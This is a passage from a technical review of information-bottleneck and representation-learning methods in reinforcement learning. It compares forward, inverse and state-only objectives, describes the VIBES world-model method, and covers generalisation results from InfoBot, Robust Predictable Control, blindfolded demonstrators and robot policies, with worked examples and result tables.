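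| Objective | Maximises | What it may discard | Sufficient for every reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | I(Z′;Z,A) | Unpredictable noise | Yes |
| State-only | I(Z′;Z) | Anything the latest action settles | No |
| Inverse | I(A;Z′\|Z) | Anything the agent doesn't control | No |

Their counterexample for the state-only objective has four places: P, Q, one with a prize and one that is empty. At P, one action leads to the prize and the other to the empty place. At Q, the two actions have the opposite effects. From either the prize or the empty place, one action leads back to P and the other to Q. If the data contain both actions equally often, I(Z′;Z) is 1 bit whether the representation separates all four places or merges P and Q, so the state-only objective doesn't favor either. But an agent that merges P and Q earns only half the best return. The forward objective falls from 2 bits to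 1 when P and Q merge, so maximizing it rules out the merger.

The inverse objective fails in the two-room example because an agent's position, counted from the left wall, is enough to work out whether it stepped left or right. The representation therefore doesn't need to include which room the agent is in, even though the room determines where the door is. Requiring the representation to predict the immediate reward as well separates the squares next to the doors, but the two middle squares can still merge. Rakelly and colleagues prove the same point with a smaller example, where the agent again earns half the best return.

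The proof for the forward objective first shows that if Z and A contain as much information as possible about what comes next, they also contain as much as possible about the total future reward. Knowing the full state then would not improve the prediction of that reward, so Z preserves the action values. The proof assumes that the data cover every state and that training finds the true maximum. The forward objective also requires Z to keep all predictable information, whether or not it affects the reward.

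Rakelly and colleagues tested all three objectives in a video game where a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each representation on 50,000 random moves, froze it, and then trained an agent on top of it. The inverse objective recorded the fruit's position poorly, because the agent doesn't control the fruit. In a version where the agent also had to open a gripper, the state-only objective did no better than chance at recording whether the gripper was open. The forward objective worked in both games. Adding ten randomly coloured circles to the background at each step increased its advantage.

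Researchers still use inverse prediction, often alongside forward prediction. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) trains one encoder on both, and *SLIP-VLA* (2026) does something similar for robots. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses inverse prediction to split the representation into controllable and uncontrollable parts.

### Why world models store the background

Random circles are easy to discard because they are unpredictable, but a film playing behind a robot is harder to discard because each frame helps to predict the next. This matters for world models, which are networks that learn to simulate the results of actions so that an agent can practise in the simulation. Dreamer, a prominent family of world models, learns its representation partly by reconstructing the camera image.

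A reconstruction loss rewards accuracy on every pixel. According to *StarWM* (2026), capacity then goes to whatever covers the most pixels, whether or not it affects what happens. In *Segment to Focus* (2026), a model trained with a reconstruction loss reproduced a distracting video and even the camera shake almost perfectly. When the loss covered only the agent's pixels, the agent stayed sharp and the rest blurred.

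*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) identifies a second cause. Dreamer assumes that the current representation contains everything from the past that could help predict the current image. The representation therefore has to carry forward any information from earlier film frames that helps predict the current one.

One solution is to train the network without having it reconstruct images. In *Contrastive World Models*, Li (2026) instead trains the representation to share information with features of future images. This method matched Dreamer on plain backgrounds and did much better with distractors. However, a film playing in the background also has predictable features, so the representation may keep them. *StarWM* also warns that methods without reconstruction may discard something the agent needs.

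### VIBES and the adversary that sees everything

Freed and colleagues' method, VIBES, makes the representation predict rewards and its own next value. It maximises the average, summed over time, of

log p(rₜ|zₜ,aₜ) + log p(zₜ|zₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁) − log p*(zₜ|history).

The first term measures *reward sufficiency*, or how well the representation and the action predict the reward. The other two measure *dynamics sufficiency* by comparing two forecasts of the next representation. One comes from the dynamics model, which receives only the previous representation and action, and the other from an adversary, p*, which receives all earlier images, actions and representations. If the encoder has dropped information that affects the next representation, the adversary can still recover it from the history and make a better forecast. Training then pushes the encoder to keep that information.

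Suppose an encoder has merged the four squares in the two rooms that offer no immediate reward. If all four are equally likely and the agent steps left, it reaches a square next to a door one time in four. The dynamics model therefore has 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the next group, while the adversary, which receives the room as input, has none. The objective penalizes the encoder by those 0.811 bits until it separates the squares. If a coin toss decided what came next, neither the dynamics model nor the adversary could predict it, so there would be no penalty.

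Freed and colleagues prove that, with a perfect adversary,

objective = constant − (what the history adds) − (model error).

"What the history adds" is the information about the next representation and the reward that the full history provides beyond the current representation and action. The model error measures how far the learned forecasts are from the best ones possible with that representation. If some encoder and model can bring both quantities to zero, every optimum does. Grouping histories by their representation then gives a bisimulation, provided the training data cover all histories and actions.

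The encoder used in practice can't reach that ideal. It adds Gaussian noise, so any history can produce any value of the representation, however unlikely. Exact reward sufficiency would then require every history to give the same rewards. The noise is small enough for the encoder to come close, and the equation above still holds. The adversary is also imperfect, but in a test on one task it outperformed the dynamics model throughout training, as it should.

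### Sufficiency does not remove the film

The VIBES objective doesn't penalise extra detail. An encoder that copied the whole history, including the film, would also satisfy both sufficiency conditions. In the two rooms, an encoder that records the lamp scores the same under the objective as one that doesn't.

A hard limit on capacity pushes the encoder to discard detail. The encoder outputs 50 numbers, scales them so that their squares add up to 1, and adds noise with a spread of 0.01. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, the result can hold at most 25 × log₂ 201 ≈ 191 bits about the history. If information about both the film and the task won't fit, the objective favours the task. But a task that needs only 50 bits would leave plenty of room for the film, and Freed and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this part of the method.

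### How well VIBES works

The main test was the Distracting Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks with background videos, a moving camera and changing body colours. Freed and colleagues trained VIBES five times on each of six tasks and tested it with background videos that were not used in training.

| Method | Mean return |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 |
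| HRSSM, the best earlier method | 599 |
| VIBES with pixel reconstruction instead of the adversary | 417 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 |

VIBES had the best mean overall and on four of the six tasks, but two older methods beat it significantly at making a simulated figure walk. Its biggest lead was in a task where an arm reaches for a randomly placed target. There its return was 930, compared with 598 for HRSSM. Freed and colleagues suspect that many other methods neglect the target because the agent can't move it, which is the same weakness the inverse objective has.

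Removing the adversary left most of the improvement over reconstruction intact. The mean fell on every task, but the drop was statistically significant on only two. The test on unseen distractors was also fairly undemanding, with four training videos, four new ones and the benchmark's easy setting.

On Realistic ManiSkill, a robot arm lifts a cube or turns a tap in front of photographed rooms. VIBES scored 562 and 757 on the two tasks, and DreamerV3 scored 607 and 851. Neither difference was significant over six runs (p = 0.25 and 0.11), but that doesn't show the two are equally good. VIBES had 3.3 million learned parameters, more than half of them in the adversary, which the agent needs only during training. DreamerV3 had 10.5 million. Training and testing used the same 88 rooms, so the agents were not tested on new backgrounds.

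These experiments also show how much information about the background the representations retained. For each image in the cube task, Freed and colleagues found the five images from other attempts with the most similar representations. With DreamerV3, 41 per cent of these showed the same room as the original image. With VIBES, 8 per cent did, still well above the 1.1 per cent expected if the representations contained no information about the room.

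In the last test, a simulated snake with 100 links had to swim to a target, guided by 401 numbers rather than images. The numbers described its joints, its velocities and the target's direction. Over four runs, VIBES learned faster and earned more reward than DreamerV3 or the reconstruction version. Many rival methods rely on techniques such as randomly cropping the image, which have no obvious equivalent for this kind of input.

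VIBES discards more than the forward objective can, because its representation only has to work for one reward. If the reward changes, the agent may need details that the encoder has learned to drop, and Freed and colleagues say the agent must then relearn the representation.

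## Do agents trained to discard detail cope better with new environments?

An agent may face larger rooms, slippery floors or dimmer lights even when its reward stays the same. An agent that ignores irrelevant details should be less confused by such changes. Since 2019, researchers have tested this idea in mazes, video games and robots, usually by adding a penalty on information to ordinary training. Discarding detail often helped, but most of these tests changed the surroundings without changing which details were relevant.

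### Mazes, platform games and simulated bodies

Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, put a price on the goal. Their agent maximises

(expected reward) − (1/β) I(A;G|S),

where S is what the agent observes, A its action and G its goal. Genewein and Braun's agent pays for information about its whole situation, but this one pays only for letting the goal affect its actions. In a T-shaped maze with a prize at the end of one arm, the corridor costs nothing, because the agent walks forward whichever arm holds the prize. The junction costs one bit. The penalty therefore favours habits that suit many goals, with exceptions only where the goal makes a real difference.

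One test used nine connected rooms with an object in one of the outer ones. The agents trained in rooms of 3 by 3 squares and then faced larger rooms without further training. InfoBot found the object 81 per cent of the time in 5-by-5 rooms and 61 per cent in 8-by-8 rooms. The same network without the penalty found it 44 and 24 per cent of the time, and a standard agent 56 and 36 per cent. In another test, agents trained in 6-by-6 mazes and then faced 11-by-11 ones. InfoBot reached the goal 64 per cent of the time, and the best of the other agents 47 per cent. Goyal and colleagues found that InfoBot followed walls through long chains of rooms and headed straight from doorway to doorway in the nine-room mazes, and neither behaviour depends on the size of the maze.

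The penalty can also apply to what the agent sees. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, used the variational bottleneck described earlier, which needs a noisy encoder. Noise is a problem for an agent that gathers its own training data, because a bad move can end an attempt early. They therefore switched the noise off whenever the agent acted or estimated values, and used it only in part of the weight updates. In mazes with a new random layout every time, this agent solved 43 per cent of the two-room layouts, compared with less than 3 per cent for the other fully trained agents. It solved 21 per cent of the three-room layouts, and the others solved none.

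They also trained agents on 500 levels of CoinRun, a platform game, and tested them on new levels of the highest difficulty. Adding the bottleneck improved a baseline already trained with weight decay and distorted images, while adding most other regularisation methods made it worse. These comparisons used three random seeds.

A smaller experiment by Igl and colleagues suggests when compression should help. They encoded the class of each example in two features, only one of which still predicted the class in the test data. The bottleneck found this lasting feature more reliably than other methods, especially with few examples. But the other feature encoded each class in several ways, so the lasting feature was also the simpler one. Igl and colleagues acknowledge that compression does not guarantee robustness when the data change, but they expect it to help in most environments because some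 underlying structure, such as the laws of physics, stays the same.

In *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020) changed both the layouts and the physics of the environments. They began training with no penalty on information and increased the penalty gradually, because a large one at the start stops the agent from learning anything. After training on three mazes, an agent with a tight bottleneck learned a fourth maze about twice as fast as an agent with no bottleneck, while a loose bottleneck made almost no difference.

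The most striking result came from CartPole, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Training covered pole lengths from 0.45 to 0.55 and push forces from 7 to 13. The ordinary agent failed with unfamiliar pole lengths, while the agent with the bottleneck scored almost perfectly even with a length of 6.8 and a force of 160. But the agent observes only the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and the speed of the pole's tip. All four matter, so the bottleneck had no obviously irrelevant input to remove. Noise in the encoder may have helped simply by making the agent less sensitive to exact readings.

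A simulated humanoid trained with the best penalty for retaining detail earned about 30 per cent more reward on average than one trained without a penalty when its mass and joint damping were changed to unfamiliar values. In CartPole, raising the penalty at first increased the number of unfamiliar conditions the agent could handle, but raising it further caused a sharp drop. A designer who cannot test the new conditions beforehand may not know where that drop begins.

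### An agent that avoids surprises

An agent can also save bits by choosing where to go. In 2021 Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, in *Robust Predictable Control*, charged an agent only for what it could not have predicted. A learned model forecasts the next representation z′ from the current representation z and action a, and the agent's reward at each step becomes

r − λ log₂ (p(z′|s′) / m(z′|z,a)).

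Here p is the encoder, m is the model's forecast, s′ is the next observation and λ is the penalty per bit. If the encoder assigns z′ a probability of 1 and the model gave it 0.9, the agent is penalized for 0.15 bits. If the model gave it 1/8, the agent is penalized for 3 bits. Earlier methods penalize each observation separately, so they don't reduce the penalty for information the agent already had.

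With a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, a simulated walking robot earned a reward of 3,562. A bottleneck with a memory earned 1,978, and the methods without one earned about 530. Limiting the bits also changed how agents behaved. In a driving simulation, agents allowed fewer bits overtook fewer cars and kept a greater distance from the car ahead. An agent needed more bits per observation when another car was within 15 metres, so keeping back reduced the number it needed.

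In experiments by Eysenbach and colleagues, agents trained to discard detail coped better with missing observations, deliberate disturbances, heavier bodies and slippery ground. They also prove that an agent acting only on its model's predictions, without new observations, loses at most √(C/2) of the maximum return, where C is the information in nats that it normally uses in an episode. Once C reaches 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits, this limit allows the agent to lose the entire return. An agent using 0.3 bits per observation would reach that point in about ten observations, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Eysenbach and colleagues name two drawbacks: agents limited to few bits often get lower returns on the original task, and the situations most worth exploring may be the hardest to compress.

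### Surplus information and new tasks

What should an agent discard if it will face tasks it has not met? Clauw, Polani and Catenacci Volpi (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Information Bottlenecks for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that train on several tasks and then use the same policy on new ones without further learning. They prove that excess information bounds the error on the new tasks. Excess information is the surplus from Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound for classifiers, with the policy's actions in place of labels:

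I(X;Z) − I(Z;A).

In the earlier example of two rooms, the best action depends only on which room the agent is in. If the 12 combinations of room, square and lamp are equally common, a full copy keeps 3.58 bits, of which 1 bit predicts the action and 2.58 are surplus. A representation of the room alone has no surplus. The surplus is a risk because an agent that has seen only a few rooms may learn to follow the lamp if it was usually lit when the door was on the left.

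*Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adapts the classifier bound in the same way for robots that learn from demonstrations. But a representation can have a small surplus and still be bad. A blank representation, for example, has no surplus, and an agent that uses it performs equally badly in every environment.

Clauw and colleagues therefore add two measures of whether tasks are similar enough for transfer. The first, which needs no encoder, compares the action probabilities that the tasks require and uses bisimulation distances to compare their rewards and dynamics. The second, Latent-Action Divergence, compares the action probabilities after encoding. If two tasks require opposite actions in situations with the same code, an agent that sees only the code cannot do well in both.

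### Demonstrators who know less

All these methods limit what the learner retains. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) instead limited what the demonstrator could see. They used behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict a demonstrator's actions. A demonstrator who sees a whole maze walks straight to the exit, and that route is of little use in another maze. If they see only the nearby squares, they have to search, and a good way of searching works in many mazes.

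The recordings given to the network still showed the full view. Only the demonstrator wore the "blindfold". Leaving out constants and smaller terms, their bound on how far the copied policy falls short of the best one is

RH [expert's error + training error + √(k I(T;Z)/m) + (ln(|Π|m/δ))/n].

T is the task, and Z is what the demonstrator keeps in mind while acting. There are m tasks with n demonstrations each, R is the largest possible total reward, and H is the number of steps in an attempt. Π is the set of policies the learner can choose from, δ sets the confidence level, and k depends on δ and the number of possible actions. Cutting the demonstrator's information about the task from 4 bits to 1 halves the square root, as would demonstrating four times as many tasks. The first term accounts for the additional mistakes a demonstrator makes when it knows too little.

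The bound indicates which way the shortfall should change, but it is too loose to predict the size of the shortfall. With 200 tasks, four actions, 1 nat of task information and 90 per cent confidence, the square-root term is about 0.30. Multiplying it by the 500 steps allowed in the maze game gives a possible shortfall of about 148 times the maximum reward, before including the constants that the bound leaves out. The theorem also assumes that the demonstrator always acts the same way given the same history, and that there are finitely many actions and policies.

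People played two maze games from Procgen, a set of video games that generates new levels automatically, and recorded 20 successful attempts at each of 200 levels. Networks trained to copy either blindfolded or non-blindfolded players scored close to the maximum on those levels. On new levels, the network that copied blindfolded players kept improving during training, while the other got slightly worse.

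Blindfolded players took 51.6 steps per maze on average, compared with 28.6 for players with a full view, so their recordings contained more data. To test whether this explained the result, Zisselman and colleagues trained another network on 4,600 full-view recordings, which matched the total number of steps in 2,000 blindfolded ones. The network still overfitted, which rules out the amount of data as the explanation. The variety of the data could still be the explanation, since blindfolded players also enter dead ends that someone with a full view would never visit.

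In the second experiment, people steered a robot arm to push pegs into matching holes. The blindfold either masked the hole in the camera image or added random noise. The table shows how often the robot succeeded after learning from demonstrations with a square and a star.

| Demonstrator's view | Successful demonstrations | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
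| Mild noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Moderate noise | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Heavy noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Hole masked | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

The gains on new shapes are very large, even allowing for the small number of attempts. But the robot also improved on the shapes it had trained with. Zisselman and colleagues attribute this to small variations in lighting and control, which people who cannot see the hole have to work around. Heavy noise made demonstrators fail often, and the robot copied their poor performance. The results strongly support blindfolding as a way to collect demonstrations, but they are weaker evidence that the number of bits explains why it works, because the blindfold also changed which situations the robot saw and how people recovered from mistakes.

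### Forty-eight tokens and a variational penalty

Two robot studies from 2026 compare different kinds of bottleneck. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built CoRP, a small network that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. A vision network turns each camera view into 256 tokens. A second module condenses these into 48, using the instruction to choose what to extract. They then removed this module, added a variational penalty, or did both, while keeping the part that generates actions the same.

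Each version was tested on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks. Ten of these, called LIBERO-Goal, share a scene, so the robot can tell what to do only from the instruction.

| What reaches the action generator | All of LIBERO | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 tokens per view | 83.2% | 55.8% |
| All tokens, with variational penalty | 77.8% | 33.6% |
| 48 tokens per view | 97.0% | 95.8% |
| 48 tokens, with variational penalty | 75.9% | 33.0% |

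Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to whether each bottleneck adapts to the instruction. The variational penalty pulls every token towards the same bell curve, whatever the instruction, while the 48-token module can extract the drawer for one instruction and the bowl for another. To check this, they kept the image fixed and swapped the instruction. The visual representation changed by 49.7 per cent with 48 tokens alone, 13.6 per cent with 48 tokens and the penalty, and 5.4 per cent with all the tokens.

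With all the tokens and the penalty, a simple classifier could identify the LIBERO-Goal task from the representation 99.9 per cent of the time, but the robot succeeded in only 33.6 per cent of attempts. The penalty seems to have removed the fine visual detail the robot needed to carry out the task.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes more than the amount of information. Each of the 48 tokens is 768 continuous values, so the module does not strictly limit how many bits pass through. Its advantage may come mainly from letting the instruction select what to keep. The main comparison also uses only one penalty strength and one random seed for training.

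LIBERO does not test new environments, because it draws its test scenes from the same distribution as the demonstrations. On another benchmark, CoRP did well in randomised scenes, but its training data included 25,000 demonstrations in such scenes.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *IronMan*, tested a robot in altered scenes and found that the variational penalty helped when combined with a module that summarised the video tokens. The robot uses features from a video-generating model, which contain much more visual detail than choosing an action requires. They trained it on LIBERO and tested it on LIBERO-Plus, which changes things such as the camera, lighting, background and layout. The robot succeeded 73.4 per cent of the time without a bottleneck, 73.2 per cent with the penalty applied directly to the video tokens, 74.3 per cent with the module alone, and 79.1 per cent with both.

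Comparing the last two versions shows that the penalty raised success from 64.2 to 78.3 per cent with noisy images and from 54.7 to 64.4 per cent with a changed camera, but only from 63.9 to 64.4 per cent with new backgrounds. The penalty therefore did little to help the robot ignore the background.

A harder test used RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots. After training only on tidy scenes, IronMan succeeded in 79.4 per cent of attempts in similar scenes and 12.1 per cent in randomised ones. The 12.1 per cent was still the second-best result in randomised scenes among the methods Zhang and colleagues compared.

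### When the discarded detail becomes the useful one

A bottleneck's measure of relevance depends on its training data. Suppose the squares and circles from earlier appear on light or dark backgrounds. In training, the background matches the label 95 per cent of the time and the shape 90 per cent. The background then carries 0.714 bits of information about the label and the shape 0.531. Each takes one bit to store, so a representation with room for only one of them keeps the background.

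If the background later matches the label only 5 per cent of the time, a classifier that relies on it falls from 95 to 5 per cent accuracy. One that relies on shape would still be 90 per cent accurate. Minimising surplus information also favours the background, because in training the background has 0.286 surplus bits and the shape has 0.469.

Compression only partly explains the drop in accuracy. Suppose a network keeps both features, and their errors are independent once the label is known. When the two features disagree in training, the background predicts the label correctly 68 per cent of the time. The network therefore learns to follow the background, and its accuracy also falls to 5 per cent after the change.

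The difference appears when the network can learn from new examples. If the background now matches the label only half the time, a network that kept information about the shape can learn to use it and reach 90 per cent accuracy, while one whose encoder discarded the shape stays at 50 per cent unless it also relearns the encoder, because the encoder's output lacks the information it needs.

There is some experimental evidence for this danger. *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (2022) reports that networks that compress more, as measured by mutual information, also tend to learn shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data but fail under other conditions.

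CoRP provides a similar example in robotics. On RoboTwin, each scene makes the task obvious, and removing the written instruction raised success in the tidy scenes from 75.8 to 78.5 per cent. On LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, removing it cut success from 95.8 to 9.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues trained separate networks for the two benchmarks, so their results don't show a single network failing in a new environment. But training a bottleneck only on scenes like RoboTwin's would favour discarding the instruction.

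### Requiring the same forecast everywhere

One remedy is to train in several environments and keep only features whose relationship with the label stays the same. Suppose the training pictures come from two collections. The background matches the label 99 per cent of the time in the first and 91 per cent in the second, while the shape matches it 90 per cent of the time in both. The probability that a label predicted from the background is right therefore differs between the collections, but for the shape it is the same. Requiring a single set of probabilities to be accurate in both collections rules out the background, even though it predicts the label better in each.

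Invariance can fail to rule out a misleading feature when the stable one settles the label completely. Let a square count as +1 and a circle as −1, and suppose the shape is now always right. Measure the brightness of the background on a scale from −1 to 1. A network that computes

shape + 0.5 × brightness

gets the right sign for every training picture in every collection. In a much darker place, with a brightness of −3, a square scores −0.5 and the network calls it a circle.

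A bottleneck removes the brightness here, which invariance cannot do. It minimises the information in the representation, and the shape carries less information than the score because it takes only two values while the score takes many. For linear classifiers, combining invariance with a bottleneck provably works whether or not the stable features fully determine the label. The proof requires the feature values in training to overlap with those that appear later.

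The remedy also needs environments that differ in how the irrelevant detail relates to the correct output. If the background matched the label 95 per cent of the time in both collections, the data would not show that the background is unreliable. Similarly, an agent trained in many rooms with the same lighting would have no data showing that it should ignore lighting.

### Testing relevance by intervening

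Another remedy is to measure how changing a feature would affect the label. The causal information bottleneck still penalizes detail through I(X;Z), but it replaces I(Z;Y) with the reduction in uncertainty about Y when someone *sets* Z. Suppose people label objects by their shape, with occasional mistakes. Changing the shape changes the probable label, and setting it reduces uncertainty about the label by 0.531 bits. Repainting the background doesn't affect the label, so the reduction is zero, however well the background predicted the label before.

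Mutual information from passive data cannot show how interventions change an outcome, so using a causal bottleneck requires knowing the causes or running experiments. The method also suits control better than prediction. A thermometer reading helps predict whether a patient is ill, but a causal bottleneck aimed at the illness would discard it because altering the reading does not change the patient's health.

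Agents can run some of these experiments themselves. A cleaning robot might always vacuum at noon, when a church bell rings. The bell may then share more information with the robot's actions than a noisy dust sensor does, even though the robot has no effect on the bell. If the robot vacuums at random times instead, its actions still affect the dust reading but no longer correlate with the bell.

*Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) describes a procedure for choosing which parts of its observations an agent should keep. The agent makes 80 attempts with a simple fixed policy and 80 with random actions. For each number in the observations, a statistical test checks whether the typical change over one, five and ten steps differs between the two sets of attempts. The agent keeps only the numbers that differ, then learns its task from them.

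The table gives the average returns with the hardest distractors, which imitate the real measurements or drift as the task progresses.

| Task | Full observation | Selected by mutual information | Selected by random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 414 | 87 | 842 |
| Running | 63 | 33 | 436 |
| Reaching a target | 8 | 13 | 907 |

In two of the three tasks, selecting by mutual information did worse than keeping everything. With milder distractors, discarding detail was sometimes unnecessary. In one version of the walking task, the agent scored 902 with the full observation and 792 with the selection based on random actions.

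Each agent performed in the environment where it trained, so these results show resistance to distractors rather than success in a new environment. The procedure also requires a robot that can act at random without doing damage. Liu and colleagues define relevance as what the agent can affect, which is narrower than the information it needs. A robot crossing a road needs to see the traffic light but cannot change it, so under this definition it would discard the light as irrelevant.
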